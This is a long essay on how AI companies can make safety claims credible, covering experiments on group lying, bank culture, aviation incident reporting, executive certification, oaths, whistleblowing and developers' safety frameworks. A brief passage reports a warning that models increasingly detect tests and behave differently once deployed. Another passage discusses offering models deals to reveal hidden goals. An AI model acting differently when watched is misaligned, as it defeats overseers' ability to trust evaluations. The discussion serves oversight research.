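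In *I Lie?* (2016), an early version of an article published in 2018, Kocher, Schudy and Spantig looked for the cause of lying in groups. They showed 273 people in Munich a video of a die roll and asked each to type in the number. Typing five paid the most, whatever the video had shown. The experimenters knew which video each person had seen, so being in a group did not make a lie harder to detect.

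Everyone first did the task alone, and between 31% and 41% misreported. In the next round, some people stayed alone while others joined an anonymous online chat with two strangers who had seen the same roll. After the chat, each person still reported privately. Of those who stayed alone, 61.5% misreported. In the chat groups where all three members had to enter the same number to earn anything, 89.7% did. In the chat groups where each member's pay depended only on their own report, 86.3% did, so the shared payoff explains little of the difference between chatting and staying alone.

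The conversation seems to have changed people's minds. Members argued for lying in 40 of the 78 groups and for honesty in only 19. Even in groups whose three members had all reported honestly the first time, 92% misreported when they shared a payoff and 79% when they did not. After being in a group, people also expected much more lying from strangers in an earlier experiment. Groups in which somebody argued for honesty lied less, but this may only be because more honest groups were more likely to include someone who argued for it.

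*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 versions of such experiments, with 10,923 participants. On a scale from 0% (groups reported honestly) to 100% (they lied for as much money as they could), the average was about 36%. Groups gave up most of what they could have gained by lying, even though nobody would have punished them. The average was 33% in the paired dice game, the most commonly used task, and about 9% in a puzzle-counting game. Results for single versions of the experiments ranged from roughly 0% to 96%.

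Two findings from these experiments are relevant to companies. People lied more when their partners lied, and they lied more in later rounds. Groups lied less, by about 17 points on the scale, when the lie hurt another participant or a charity and not just the experimenter's budget. But an employee who softens a safety finding can seldom picture a specific person it will hurt.

### Do bankers lie more at work?

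Colleagues, unlike strangers in a chat room, share professional habits. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tried to measure the effect of such habits on 128 employees of a large international bank. Some first answered questions about their job, and the rest about matters such as how much television they watched. Each then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results online. A winning toss was worth about $20, but they collected their winnings only if they did at least as well as a randomly chosen participant in an earlier study.

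Bank employees who had answered the questions about leisure reported 51.6% winning tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reporting. Those who had just thought about their job reported 58.2%, and Cohn and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of them cheated. Thinking about their job had no significant effect on 133 people in other industries, and Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of banking weakened an ordinary norm of honesty. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, replied that the data allow another interpretation.

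Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment in the Middle East, Europe and the Asia Pacific region with 1,282 people, 768 of them bankers, but reminding bankers of their work made no significant difference to their honesty. However, only two of the 27 institutions they approached agreed to take part, both commercial banks, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). After the publicity around the first study, a bank with doubts about its own culture had good reason to refuse.

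Neither study settles whether banking makes people dishonest. The first covered mainly one bank and warned against applying its result to the whole industry. The second may have included only the banks with the least to worry about. Anyone studying honesty inside AI companies will face the same obstacle, because the companies can decline to take part.

### From dice to companies

Cohn and Maréchal (2015) found that school pupils who cheated in an experimental task were also more likely to disrupt lessons, skip homework and miss school. Cheating in an experiment is therefore some evidence of a person's character, but a company's published errors depend on much more than the character of its staff.

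The experiments differ from office life in ways that could push the results in either direction. Nobody in them risks dismissal, a lawsuit or a ruined reputation, so they may overstate how much people would lie at work. Leib and colleagues found an average of 46.5% on their scale in laboratories and 37.5% online, but only 12.7% in field studies. Most of the field studies were laboratory games played in other places, and only two versions observed everyday behaviour, by giving pairs of restaurant diners too much change. The experiments may also understate lying at work, because participants have no boss to please and no career to protect. To gain, they have to state a plain falsehood, such as reporting a six after rolling a two, which is much harder on the conscience than leaving a number out of a summary.

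The experiments show that people who are fairly honest alone can persuade each other to lie within minutes, and that the way an organiser pays them changes how much they lie. The people who design a company control pay and, to some extent, who talks to whom. But none of the experiments measures whether people pass bad news up a hierarchy, so their figures, including the 81.5%, are not estimates of dishonesty in firms.

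### Separating those who measure from those who sell

The simplest remedy is to ensure testers gain nothing from a good result. Weisel and Shalvi tried something similar in one version of their game, paying the second player a fixed one euro per round whether or not the numbers matched. Reported matches fell from 81.5% of rounds to about 42%. Giving the fixed payment to the first player instead had much the same effect, even though only the second player could create a match.

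That is a large improvement, but 42% is still well over twice the honest rate. Many second players lied when only their partner stood to profit. A tester on a fixed salary may likewise make a result look better than it was to help colleagues who have worked on a release for months, and moving the tester to another department will not remove that loyalty.

The bank study gives weaker support. Employees in support units such as risk management and human resources reported more honestly than traders, private bankers and asset managers. Distance from sales may have kept them honest, but those jobs may also attract different sorts of people.

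At an AI company, owning stock can give testers a financial reason not to report bad findings, even if they work in a separate department. Suppose a tester holds $2 million of company stock, and a bad finding would delay a release and cut the share price by 3%. Reporting it would cost the tester $60,000. To remove this incentive, the company would have to pay testers in something other than stock, which might make them harder to recruit.

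Testers who work separately from the engineers may not learn where a model is likely to fail, and the engineers may find them easier to ignore.

### A line to the board

Even honest testers depend on others to pass their results upward. A direct reporting line from risk staff to the board of directors reduces the number of people involved. If the finding about cyberattacks went through two people instead of five, and each still had an 80% chance of passing it on, it would have a 64% chance of reaching the board instead of 33%.

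A company can keep both routes open. If they were independent of each other, the chance that at least one would deliver the finding is

1 − (1 − 0.33) × (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.76.

A second reporting route helps less if the same team leader decides what enters both routes, so testers need to be able to use the second one without that leader's permission.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure of this kind for AI developers, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each risk would have a named person responsible for managing it. The board would oversee senior managers' decisions, and an audit function would be free to challenge those decisions. There is no record yet of how well this structure works at an AI company.

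A board can do little with news it does not understand. Directors who meet a few times a year may not see why 18 failures in 60 attempts matter, and will probably ask the chief executive to explain. Reporting directly to the top also does not help when the person there is willing to deceive. At Philip Morris, the vice president for research told the president about the danger to pregnant women, but the president denied it on television.

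### Internal audit

Reporting lines rely on somebody choosing to speak, whereas internal auditors check the records themselves. At the imaginary AI company, they would compare the testers' original records with the summary, the advice to the chief executive and the draft system card. They would rediscover the 30% figure when they compared the records with the summary.

Auditors can often detect dropped findings without checking every record. Suppose testers recorded twenty unfavourable findings and managers dropped four of them. An auditor who picks five of the twenty at random and traces each one through later reports has a 72% chance of picking at least one that was dropped. With ten, the chance is about 96%. This works only if testers log every result in a register that managers can't edit, and it can't reveal tests that nobody ran.

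The American telephone company WorldCom shows both the strength and the weakness of internal audit. In 2002 its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had booked billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which inflated its profits. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked Cooper to postpone the work. She took the matter to the board's audit committee, and the company dismissed Sullivan and announced a misstatement of $3.8 billion. But by then the fraud had run for more than a year. The auditors answered to Sullivan on most day-to-day matters, and if they had not also been able to report to the board, the audit could easily have ended when he asked Cooper to postpone it.

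Campos and colleagues want auditors to be insulated from peer pressure. The Munich study is a reason to take this seriously, since misreporting was 25 to 28 percentage points more common among people who had chatted in groups with strangers for a few minutes than among people who stayed alone. An auditor who eats lunch with the product team every day could be influenced in the same way.

### Reporting without punishment

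People often hide bad news because it reflects badly on them. A tester may have forgotten a test, or an engineer may have accidentally switched off a safeguard. Margarita Leib, writing in Scientific American, suggests that managers should act against even small deceits before they spread, but should also forgive people for their own part in wrongdoing if they come forward. These policies conflict unless the organisation is clear about which acts it will forgive, a distinction American aviation has been making for fifty years.

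In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead, under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use the system.

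NASA's analysts read each report and sometimes telephone its author for details. They then remove the names and send the author a dated strip of paper as proof of the report. When they see a hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it. They also publish many of the reports in a searchable database.

The protection has two parts. FAA rules forbid the agency to use a report as evidence against its author. The agency may still learn of the mistake in some other way, for instance from radar. In that case it can record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot meets these conditions:

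- The violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of competence or qualification.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities without removing the names. A pilot who broke a rule on purpose can report it, but gets no relief from the penalty. Otherwise, pilots could break rules deliberately and avoid punishment by reporting themselves.

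In recent years NASA has received roughly 100,000 reports a year, and the total since 1976 has passed two million. People might otherwise have kept this bad news to themselves. The counts don't measure how common any mistake is, because reporting is voluntary. A pilot who suspects that the FAA noticed an error has more reason to file than one who is sure nobody saw. If reports of an error double, pilots may be making it twice as often or may have become more willing to admit it. NASA treats the count as a minimum, so 500 reports of an error mean that it happened at least 500 times. NASA also cannot confirm most of what people report.

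An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system would have trouble keeping reports anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly the same approach, so an unnamed report could come from any of them. But perhaps six people have tested a particular unreleased model in a particular way, and their managers would know at once who wrote the report. AI employees also mostly fear penalties from their employer. The FAA's promise to pilots covers only its own penalties, so an airline can still discipline a pilot unless it has made a promise of its own.

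### What AI developers have in place

The main developers' published policies describe, in varying detail, who hears about dangerous results. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) assigns an internal Safety Advisory Group to review test results and safeguards. The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a person they designate makes the final decision. The board can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can ask for reports. Those reports come from the company's leadership, so on paper the board gets much of its news from the people it is meant to oversee. The framework also invites any employee to raise concerns about breaches, which OpenAI promises to investigate.

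The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave staff more of a separate route. They could report breaches of the policy anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to tell the board about serious ones. The policy promised protection from retaliation, and staff could take complaints about the officer to a board member instead. But the officer also approved decisions to train and release models, so a complaint could go to the person who had approved the decision in question. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, when it updated the policy in October 2024.

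On the same occasion Anthropic admitted some breaches of its own policy. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The failings were small, and the company judged that they carried little risk. Still, someone inside had noticed them, and the news was not lost before publication.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025 versions) says that when a model reaches a warning threshold, governance bodies such as the company's safety councils will review the response. It doesn't say which of them, if any, could stop a release over the objections of senior executives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found this still unclear in mid-2026, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. Its reviewers also urged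 OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Overriding a warning is a different problem from filtering it out, because a chief executive who overrules the group has at least heard the bad news. But staff who see their warnings overruled a few times may stop sending them.

The index's reviewers were more critical of other companies. At xAI they found no procedure that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so a tester's bad result had no set route to that decision. Meta had a reasonable written policy for employees who report problems, but the reviewers judged that the company undermined it by suppressing dissent. Across the industry, they found that safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions. The reviewers graded the companies from outside, using public documents and the answers of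 the five companies that returned a questionnaire, and could not observe how any company handled a finding internally.

According to the Future of Life Institute, four large developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach agreed danger limits. If a bad test result no longer forces a halt, managers have less reason to hide it, but reporting it also does less good.

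Outside rules have begun to require some of the missing oversight. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to divide responsibility for severe risks. A board committee should oversee the risks, a senior executive who does not also run research or product development should monitor them, and someone such as a head of internal audit should give the board independent assurance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The code is recent, and a company can still fill these posts with people who don't challenge anyone.

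California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. Developers must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and must share reports and responses with directors and senior officers at least once a quarter. The quarterly rule counters filtering, because a middle manager can no longer stop a report from reaching the top of the company.

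The law does not require companies to publish how many reports they receive. Even the count alone would be useful if readers treated it as the minimum number of problems, as NASA does with its own count. A developer with thousands of employees would deserve more suspicion if it received no internal reports in a year than if it received fifty.

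## People who answer personally for what is said

Even if a company's leaders learn of every bad result, they can still publish something false. An outsider who distrusts the company may trust particular people in it, such as a scientist with a long public record or an engineer who used to work for a competitor. If these people see the evidence, read each safety claim before publication and have openly promised never to support a false one, their reputations give the outsider a reason to believe the company's claims.

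An individual can sometimes make this promise more credibly than a company can. A company that expects one release to decide its future may care little about its reputation afterwards, whereas a 35-year-old scientist will probably want to work in the field for decades. But the scientist may own stock in the company, and could lose more from a delayed release than from a damaged reputation.

The public has to know who these people are. Otherwise, if an employee refuses to approve a statement, a manager can ask somebody else and no outsider will hear about it. If readers expect the same five signatures on every system card and find only four, they will ask why one is missing.

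### The odds that everyone goes along

Suppose 50 people at a company can tell that a planned statement is false, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing to go along with it and telling outsiders. The lie stays hidden only if all 50 comply, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

The result depends heavily on how many people know and how likely each is to refuse:

| People who know | Lie survives if each has a 1% chance of refusing | 5% chance | 10% chance |
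|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.5% |

Outsiders can use this to decide how much to believe. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 30% chance that a claim is false. If it is false, there is an 8% chance that nobody objects. If it is true, nobody has a reason to object. When they hear no objection, the chance that the claim is false falls to

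(0.3 × 0.08) ÷ (0.3 × 0.08 + 0.7) ≈ 3%.

In practice, safety researchers also object to true statements, because they disagree about what their tests show. If each of the 50 had a 1% chance of publicly disputing a true claim, about two true claims in five would draw an objection. Outsiders would then have to judge the reasons for each objection, so a promise to refuse is more useful if it includes a promise to explain why.

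### Why refusals are not independent

The 8% figure depends on the assumption that each person decides alone, and hiring is one thing that undermines it. An average of 5% can hide large differences between people. If ten of the 50 each have a 25% chance of refusing and the other 40 always comply, the lie still has only a 6% chance of surviving. But if eight of those ten leave, its chance rises to 56%.

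This can happen without a plan if managers hire people who share their confidence in the company and those who lose confidence find other jobs. At OpenAI, the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, dissolved in 2024, and Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for advanced AI, left that October. Gizmodo lists several later departures, and also the end of a successor team in February 2026. Each departure changes who is left to object, though none of this is evidence that OpenAI asked anyone to lie.

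Loyalty makes people's choices correlated. If half of all companies have a loyal culture, in which each employee has a 0.5% chance of refusing, and half have an independent one, in which the chance is 9.5%, the average is still 5%. With 50 informed people, a lie survives 78% of the time in a loyal company and less than 1% of the time in an independent one, or about 39% of the time overall. An outsider who cannot tell which kind of company made the claim, and who starts with the same 30% doubt, should still put the chance of a falsehood at 14% after hearing no objection. If all 50 simply follow one admired senior scientist, they protect the public no better than one person would, and the lie survives 95% of the time.

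Secrecy leaves fewer people able to recognise a false claim. AI developers have good reasons to limit access, since competitors and foreign governments may want to steal their work. But if only six employees have seen both the test results and the draft statement, there is a 74% chance that none of them exposes the lie, even when each decides independently. Control over publication has a similar effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" to Fortune (2024) and objected to the influence of communications staff over what the company published.

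A few well-chosen signers could make up for much of this. Five signers who each have a 40% chance of refusing give the same 8% chance that nobody refuses as 50 people with a 5% chance each. A company that wanted to be believed could choose signers from different teams, pay them in something other than stock, and let an outside body nominate one or two of them.

### Signing under threat of prison

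American law has required something like this for company accounts since 2002. In the scandals of that period, senior executives said they had not known what their accountants were doing. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law about five weeks after WorldCom announced its misstatement.

Under section 302 of the Act, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must each sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. They certify that:

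- they have reviewed the report;
- as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of an important fact and omits nothing that would make its statements misleading;
- as far as they know, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition;
- they are responsible for internal controls that bring important information to them, and have evaluated those controls;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by others with a significant role in them.

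The signers vouch for the statements only "as far as they know", but the certificate also makes them responsible for the flow of information. Without that responsibility, they would have a reason to know as little as possible. Many companies responded by asking lower managers to sign similar certificates for their own departments, which extends personal responsibility to people closer to the facts.

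Section 906 requires a further certificate, backed by criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that does not comply faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years. Under section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the two executives can also lose any bonuses they received, and any profits they made from selling its stock, in the year after the faulty report.

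The evidence that all this improved accounts is encouraging but hard to interpret. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied two ways of making profits look better. A company can adjust its accounting estimates, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or it can change what it does, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Manipulation of estimates grew steadily until 2002 and fell after the Act, while manipulation through real decisions increased. Managers seem to have partly switched to a method that leaves the accounts accurate but may harm the business.

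Nobody can say how much of the change the signatures caused. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required tests of internal controls, and the scandals had frightened managers and auditors.

Investors' reactions offer a narrower test. In the summer of 2002, the American securities regulator ordered the chief executives of several hundred large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that share prices hardly responded. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that banking companies' shares rose when their chief executives certified. Banks' assets are unusually hard for outsiders to value, so investors may learn more from a personal guarantee at a bank than at a shop or a factory.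 If that explanation is right, certification by AI developers might be informative too, since outsiders find their models hard to assess.

The hospital company HealthSouth shows how a signature requirement can fail. Its managers had been inflating profits for years when the new rules arrived. Weston Smith, the chief financial officer, was reluctant to sign the first certification in August 2002, but colleagues persuaded him. He went to federal prosecutors early the next year, which ended the fraud. It had overstated earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five people who had served as chief financial officer pleaded guilty. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, had also signed, but he denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him on every count in 2005.

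Fifteen people from HealthSouth pleaded guilty. If each had independently had a 5% chance of refusing in each of six years, the fraud would have had about a 1% chance of lasting that long. One famous fraud cannot establish a rate, because frauds that somebody stops in the first month do not become famous. Still, the fraud's duration is easier to explain if the people involved took their lead from each other. The certificate did at least make Smith confront the question, and the prospect of prison may have helped change his mind later.

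An AI developer could adopt a similar certificate for system cards. The chief executive and the head of testing would certify that they had read the full results, that the card left out nothing whose absence would make it misleading, and that they had told the board about every serious failure. But frightened signers might prefer vague statements, because "The model showed limited ability to assist attackers" is much safer to sign than "the model gave usable help in 18 of 60 attempts". The certificate would therefore work better if the company also had to report specific figures.

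### Do oaths make people honest?

An oath relies mainly on conscience, and researchers have tested oaths more directly than they have tested certification. For *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*, Zickfeld and colleagues recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Some made no promise, while the rest first agreed to one of 21 honesty oaths that 44 researchers had helped to propose and select.

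Ten of the 21 oaths significantly increased compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved tax evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, although the experts did somewhat better. Solemn wording may therefore not be enough when a company writes an oath for its staff.

The participants made their promise just before the task and then acted alone, for small sums. An employee might have made the promise three years before a manager asks for a favour, and the manager can affect the employee's career. The experiment is good evidence that a well-worded promise can reduce private cheating, but much weaker evidence that it would help someone refuse a manager's request.

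An earlier, more famous finding turned out to be worthless. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. The evidence included two laboratory experiments and data on more than 13,000 car insurance policies. Drivers who signed at the top supposedly reported about 10% more mileage, although higher mileage could raise their premiums.

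All the original authors later joined a larger attempt to confirm the result. In *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) found no effect in six new studies. They also noticed that the two groups of drivers had very different mileages before anyone signed, which should not happen when a company assigns forms at random.

In August 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The distances that customers had supposedly driven were spread almost evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with nobody above 50,000. Real drivers cluster around a typical distance, and a few drive much further. Drivers also tend to round their mileage to the nearest hundred or thousand, but the second set of readings lacked this rounding. The fraud could be detected only after the authors published the underlying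 data in 2020. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021, after advice on making people honest had relied partly on the fabricated data for nine years.

Some oaths carry penalties. Since 2015, people who work at Dutch banks have had to take an oath and follow a code of conduct, and a disciplinary body can fine them up to €25,000 or bar them from the industry for up to three years. A penalty from outside the company gives employees a practical reason they can offer a manager for refusing to break the code: "I could lose my right to work in this industry." Legal protection for employees who refuse would strengthen that answer.

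### Putting the promise in writing

An oath is usually a sentence or two, and people can disagree about what it covers. A written honesty policy can specify which statements it covers, what the exceptions are and who checks. For example, Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) is a detailed sample policy for what a company tells its own AI models. Forethought offers it as a rough research note to start discussion.

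Developers routinely place models in invented situations to see what they do. If a company then makes a model a sincere offer, such as payment for revealing that its goals differ from the company's, the model could reasonably treat the offer as another test. To address this, Lukas Finnveden proposed in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that the company decide in advance when it will be honest, say so publicly and keep to it.

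In Forethought's version, the company reserves a pair of text markers and promises never to intentionally deceive a model with a statement placed between them. It would use the markers rarely, when a model might otherwise distrust something important. Outside the markers, it could still invent test scenarios, but it must not make false offers of cooperation to deceive any version of a model it has created that doesn't know about the policy or is confused about it.

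The promise about the markers has two exceptions. First, the text a model initially learns from may contain false statements between the markers, because it will include public discussion of the policy. Second, the company may test a model with false statements between the markers if the model has to withstand every possible input and the company cannot filter the markers out, but it must first train the model not to rely on the markers.

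Much of the draft concerns enforcement. Only designated administrators could use the markers, and filters would remove them from everybody else's messages. The company would log every authorised use and every known unauthorised use. Each quarter a compliance officer would review the log and publish a report on whether the company had followed the policy. The company would encourage staff to expose violations and promise not to retaliate against them. It also could not remove examples of its own violations from a model's training data, since training a model only on the successes would give it a false picture of the company's record.

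Forethought's draft policy does not include a procedure for changing it or specify which promises are firmest, although Forethought strongly recommends that any real policy do both. The section on compensating models for harm states an intention but makes no firm commitments. Forethought also acknowledges that staff might read a list of specific promises as permission to do anything the list does not forbid. This could happen with any honesty policy. For example, an employee told never to publish a false figure may conclude that leaving out a true one is fine.

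One idea in Finnveden's exceptions would also be useful for public statements. He thinks developers have good reasons to give models some false information, for instance about how to build dangerous weapons. But he notes that a company could tell a model that some of what it has learned on a subject is false, without saying which parts. The model would be left uncertain but, in his view, not deceived. Similarly, a developer that must keep a test result secret for security reasons can say that it has withheld a result about biological weapons, so that readers know the published results are incomplete.

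Finnveden also suggests that a company guarantee only what it can stand behind. In an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, researchers offered the AI model Claude a deal to reveal whether it disagreed with its training. They kept their main commitments, but the prompt contained false statements about that training. Finnveden would have added a notice that some of what the model had been told might be inaccurate, but that the researchers would honour these specific commitments.

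A company could likewise mark a few public claims, such as its results on tests for dangerous abilities, as ones that named people have checked and will answer for, but readers might then distrust its other claims. Under Forethought's draft, models should not treat missing markers as significant evidence of deception, but a sceptical public would probably wonder why the company had declined to guarantee a particular claim. That suspicion might usefully push the company to guarantee more claims.

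Finnveden expects public promises to last longer than private ones, because dropping them is embarrassing. But the embarrassment depends on somebody noticing. The quarterly report in Forethought's draft would help people notice, provided the compliance officer can publish bad news without the approval of the people it embarrasses.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. He oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, according to an AFP report in Japan Today, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. In early October 2026 he announced in an essay for The Atlantic that he had left after three and a half years. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken'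 tech culture*).

OpenAI releases its systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the essay.

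In these accounts, Robinson does not claim that any of the 12 reports was false or that anyone pressed him to approve a false one. He wrote that his former colleagues "try to make good choices". A report can describe hurried tests truthfully, so his resignation does not show that OpenAI lied in its launch reports. It does give readers a reason to ask how much the tests could have found in the time available. Robinson also warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and may behave differently once they are in use. If so, even an honest and complete report of test results could mislead readers about how a model will behave.

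Some online critics replied that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience should disclose how much company stock they own and have sold. 爱范儿 also quotes a defender who answered that people without money often cannot afford to speak, and that being rich enough to speak does not make someone wrong. Robinson's finances are relevant to how far readers should trust his general judgement of the culture, but they matter much less for claims that others can check, such as whether OpenAI employs anyone who has worked in nuclear safety.

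The resignation came after the 12 launches, so it gives readers no way to tell which reports deserve less trust. If Robinson had personally certified each report, or publicly declined to, readers could have compared one launch with another.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Outsiders can hardly check that last assurance. But in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model that had failed the company's own safety tests, which is better evidence of care because the company gave something up.

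## Insiders who speak: protection, rewards and gag clauses

An employee can refuse to sign a false statement, but the company can still publish it without their name. To stop publication or get the statement corrected, the employee may have to tell a senior manager, a regulator or a journalist what they know. An insider who does this is a whistleblower.

Executives can be deterred from lying if they believe that an employee might report it, even if nobody ever does. The developer in the earlier example would gain $50 million from a false safety claim and faces a $200 million penalty if the truth is discovered, which outsiders have a 10% chance of doing. Suppose ten employees also know that the claim is false, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The overall chance of detection is then about 19%, and the lie is still profitable. If each has a 2% chance, the overall chance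 rises to about 26% and the expected penalty to $53 million, so the lie is no longer profitable.

Secrecy also weakens this deterrent. If three employees know instead of ten, at the same 2% each, the chance of detection drops to about 15%.

### What an insider weighs

An employee who is thinking of speaking has several things to consider:

- Their job. The company may dismiss them, and other employers may be wary of hiring them.
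- Their equity. Shares in an AI company can be worth many years' salary, and the company may be able to cancel them or block their sale.
- Legal risk. Most employees have signed confidentiality agreements. An American law of 2016 protects people who reveal trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do it to report a suspected violation of law.
- Proof. The evidence is usually on the company's computers, and copying it may break the company's rules.
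- Whether anyone will act. A regulator may lack the staff, the expertise or the legal power to do anything.

Suppose a researcher thinks that if she reports her company, there is a 50% chance it will identify and punish her, which would cost her $2 million in equity and $300,000 in lost pay. Her expected loss is $1.15 million. If she also thinks there is only a 20% chance that a regulator will act, reporting makes sense only if she values a successful report at more than $5.75 million, counting both any reward and the good it would do. If the company could not take her equity, that threshold would fall to $750,000. Doubling the chance that the regulator acts would halve either threshold.

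### Who exposes corporate fraud

Many employees speak out despite the personal consequences. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those against smaller companies, those that judges had dismissed and those that settled for little money. They then searched about 800 news articles per case to find the person or body that set off the exposure. For the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

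Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Journalists and regulators from outside finance exposed 13% each. The true figure for employees may be higher, because a fraud that an employee secretly leaked to a reporter would be credited to the press. Almost all the cases ended in settlements without admission of wrongdoing, so some may not have been frauds. Nobody knows who would have exposed the frauds that never came out.

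The False Claims Act, an American law from the Civil War, lets a private citizen sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and keep part of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%. Such rewards are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds but only 14% of those in other industries, and the difference remained after they adjusted for other features of the industries.

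A difference in shares can be misleading because employees' share also depends on how many frauds others expose. Suppose that without rewards employees expose 14 frauds and others expose 86. If rewards only lead employees to expose frauds before others do, a 41% share means they expose 41 of the same 100. If rewards instead bring out frauds that would have stayed hidden, employees must expose about 60 to reach that share, because others still expose 86. In either case, employees in health care exposed roughly three or four times as many frauds, although other features of the industry may explain part of this.

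Employees in the study often suffered for blowing the whistle. In 45% of the employee cases, the person stayed anonymous. Of those whose names became public, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly, though this percentage comes from only 17 people. Some employees also received large rewards. The successful False Claims Act whistleblowers in the sample received $46.7 million on average.

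Legal protection alone seemed to achieve little. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies from retaliation for reporting fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it affected how often employees exposed fraud, but the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the accounting scandals and the reforms that followed. The sample ended in 2004, so employees had little time to learn about their new rights or see whether courts would enforce them.

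### What rewards change

A comparison between industries cannot prove that rewards caused the difference. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used a better test in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. Federal appeals courts in the United States each cover a group of districts, and three of their decisions, made at different times, made False Claims Act suits more rewarding for whistleblowers only in the deciding court's districts. Because potential whistleblowers had no control over these decisions, Dey and colleagues could compare affected and unaffected districts before and after each one. They used more than 5,000 suits from 1994 to 2012.

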